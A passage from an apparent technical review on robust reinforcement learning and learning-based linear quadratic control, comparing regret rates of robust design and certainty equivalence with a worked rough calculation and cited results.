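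*Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lim, Xu and Mannor, 2013) studies a more restricted problem in which the learner also interacts with the real system. For some state-action pairs, the next state follows a fixed but unknown distribution. For others, an adversary picks the distribution from a known set and may change it at any time. The learner doesn't know which pairs the adversary controls. In Appel and Kosoy's terms, every hypothesis assigns to each pair either a single distribution or that known set.

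The algorithm starts by assuming that each action has fixed outcome probabilities in each state. If the observed outcomes are statistically inconsistent with that assumption, it marks the state and action as adversarial and plans for the worst case there from then on. For example, an action that succeeds in 70% of its first 500 trials and 30% of the next 500 almost certainly has no fixed success rate, since the 95% sampling error for the difference between the two groups is about 6 percentage points.

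Regret is measured against the worst-case return of a controller that knows from the start which parts are adversarial, and it grows at a rate similar to ordinary learning without an adversary. As with Kosoy's agent, an adversary that behaves well enough to go unnoticed does little harm. The learner also avoids planning for an adversary everywhere, which a standard rectangular model would require if the designer did not know which parts were adversarial. But the designer still has to supply the set from which the adversary chooses.

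### What caution costs in linear control

The meaning of a √*T* regret rate depends on the setting. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, researchers usually compare the learner with a controller that knows the true matrices *A* and *B* and minimises the long-run average cost. The disturbances are random rather than adversarial, so regret is extra cost that the learner actually incurs. In the setting of Lu and colleagues, a learner can have high regret while earning the maximum reward in every training episode. In Kosoy's setting, an agent can earn more than the benchmark if nature is lenient.

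*Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean et al., 2018) gave an efficient algorithm with regret of order *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. The algorithm alternates between estimating the system and designing a controller that allows for the remaining estimation error, and it adds random noise to the inputs to keep improving the estimates. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania et al., 2019) showed that certainty equivalence achieves regret of order √*T* if the controller also adds noise that fades over time.

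The difference comes from how the extra cost depends on the model error ε. Dean and colleagues' bound on the extra cost of the robust design is proportional to ε. With certainty equivalence, the extra cost grows only as ε² when the error is small enough, because the cost changes little near the best controller. In the earlier example *x*<sub>t+1</sub> = *x*<sub>t</sub> + *bu*<sub>t</sub> + *w*<sub>t</sub>, an error of 10% in *b* raises the average cost by about 1%, and an error of 1% raises it by about 0.01%.

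A rough calculation gives both rates. Noise of variance σ² adds a cost of about σ²*T* over the run and reduces the model error to about 1/(σ√*T*). The total extra cost is then

$$\sigma^2 T + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma} \quad\text{(robust design)}, \qquad \sigma^2 T + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \quad\text{(certainty equivalence)}$$

Choosing σ² to balance the two terms gives *T*<sup>2/3</sup> for the robust design and √*T* for certainty equivalence. With *T* = 1,000,000 and all constants ignored:

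| | Robust design | Certainty equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Model error | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Extra cost from noise | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Extra cost from model error | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The robust controller explores more in this calculation, with ten times the noise variance, and ends up with a better model. Its bound charges more for each unit of error, so it has to reduce the error further. The tenfold difference in regret is a difference between proven upper bounds, and the robust method may do better in practice than its bound suggests. (More careful exploration designs, such as that of Umenberger and colleagues, also choose which directions to excite.)

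No method can improve on the √*T* rate in general. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that the best possible regret for a system with *d*<sub>x</sub> states and *d*<sub>u</sub> inputs is of order

$$\sqrt{d_u^2\, d_x\, T}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Certainty equivalence with simple random noise achieves this rate if the controller keeps refining its estimates.

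The robust design has a higher regret bound, but it guarantees, with high probability, that the controller stabilises every system consistent with the estimated error. Certainty equivalence has no such guarantee until the estimates are accurate enough, as the earlier example with *b* as low as 0.4 showed. Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm avoids this problem by starting with a controller already known to stabilise the system and switching to certainty equivalence only when the estimates are good enough. A designer without such a controller needs a robust design, or another safeguard, early in the run. Even then, low regret does not limit the state's peak, as Ho's examples showed.
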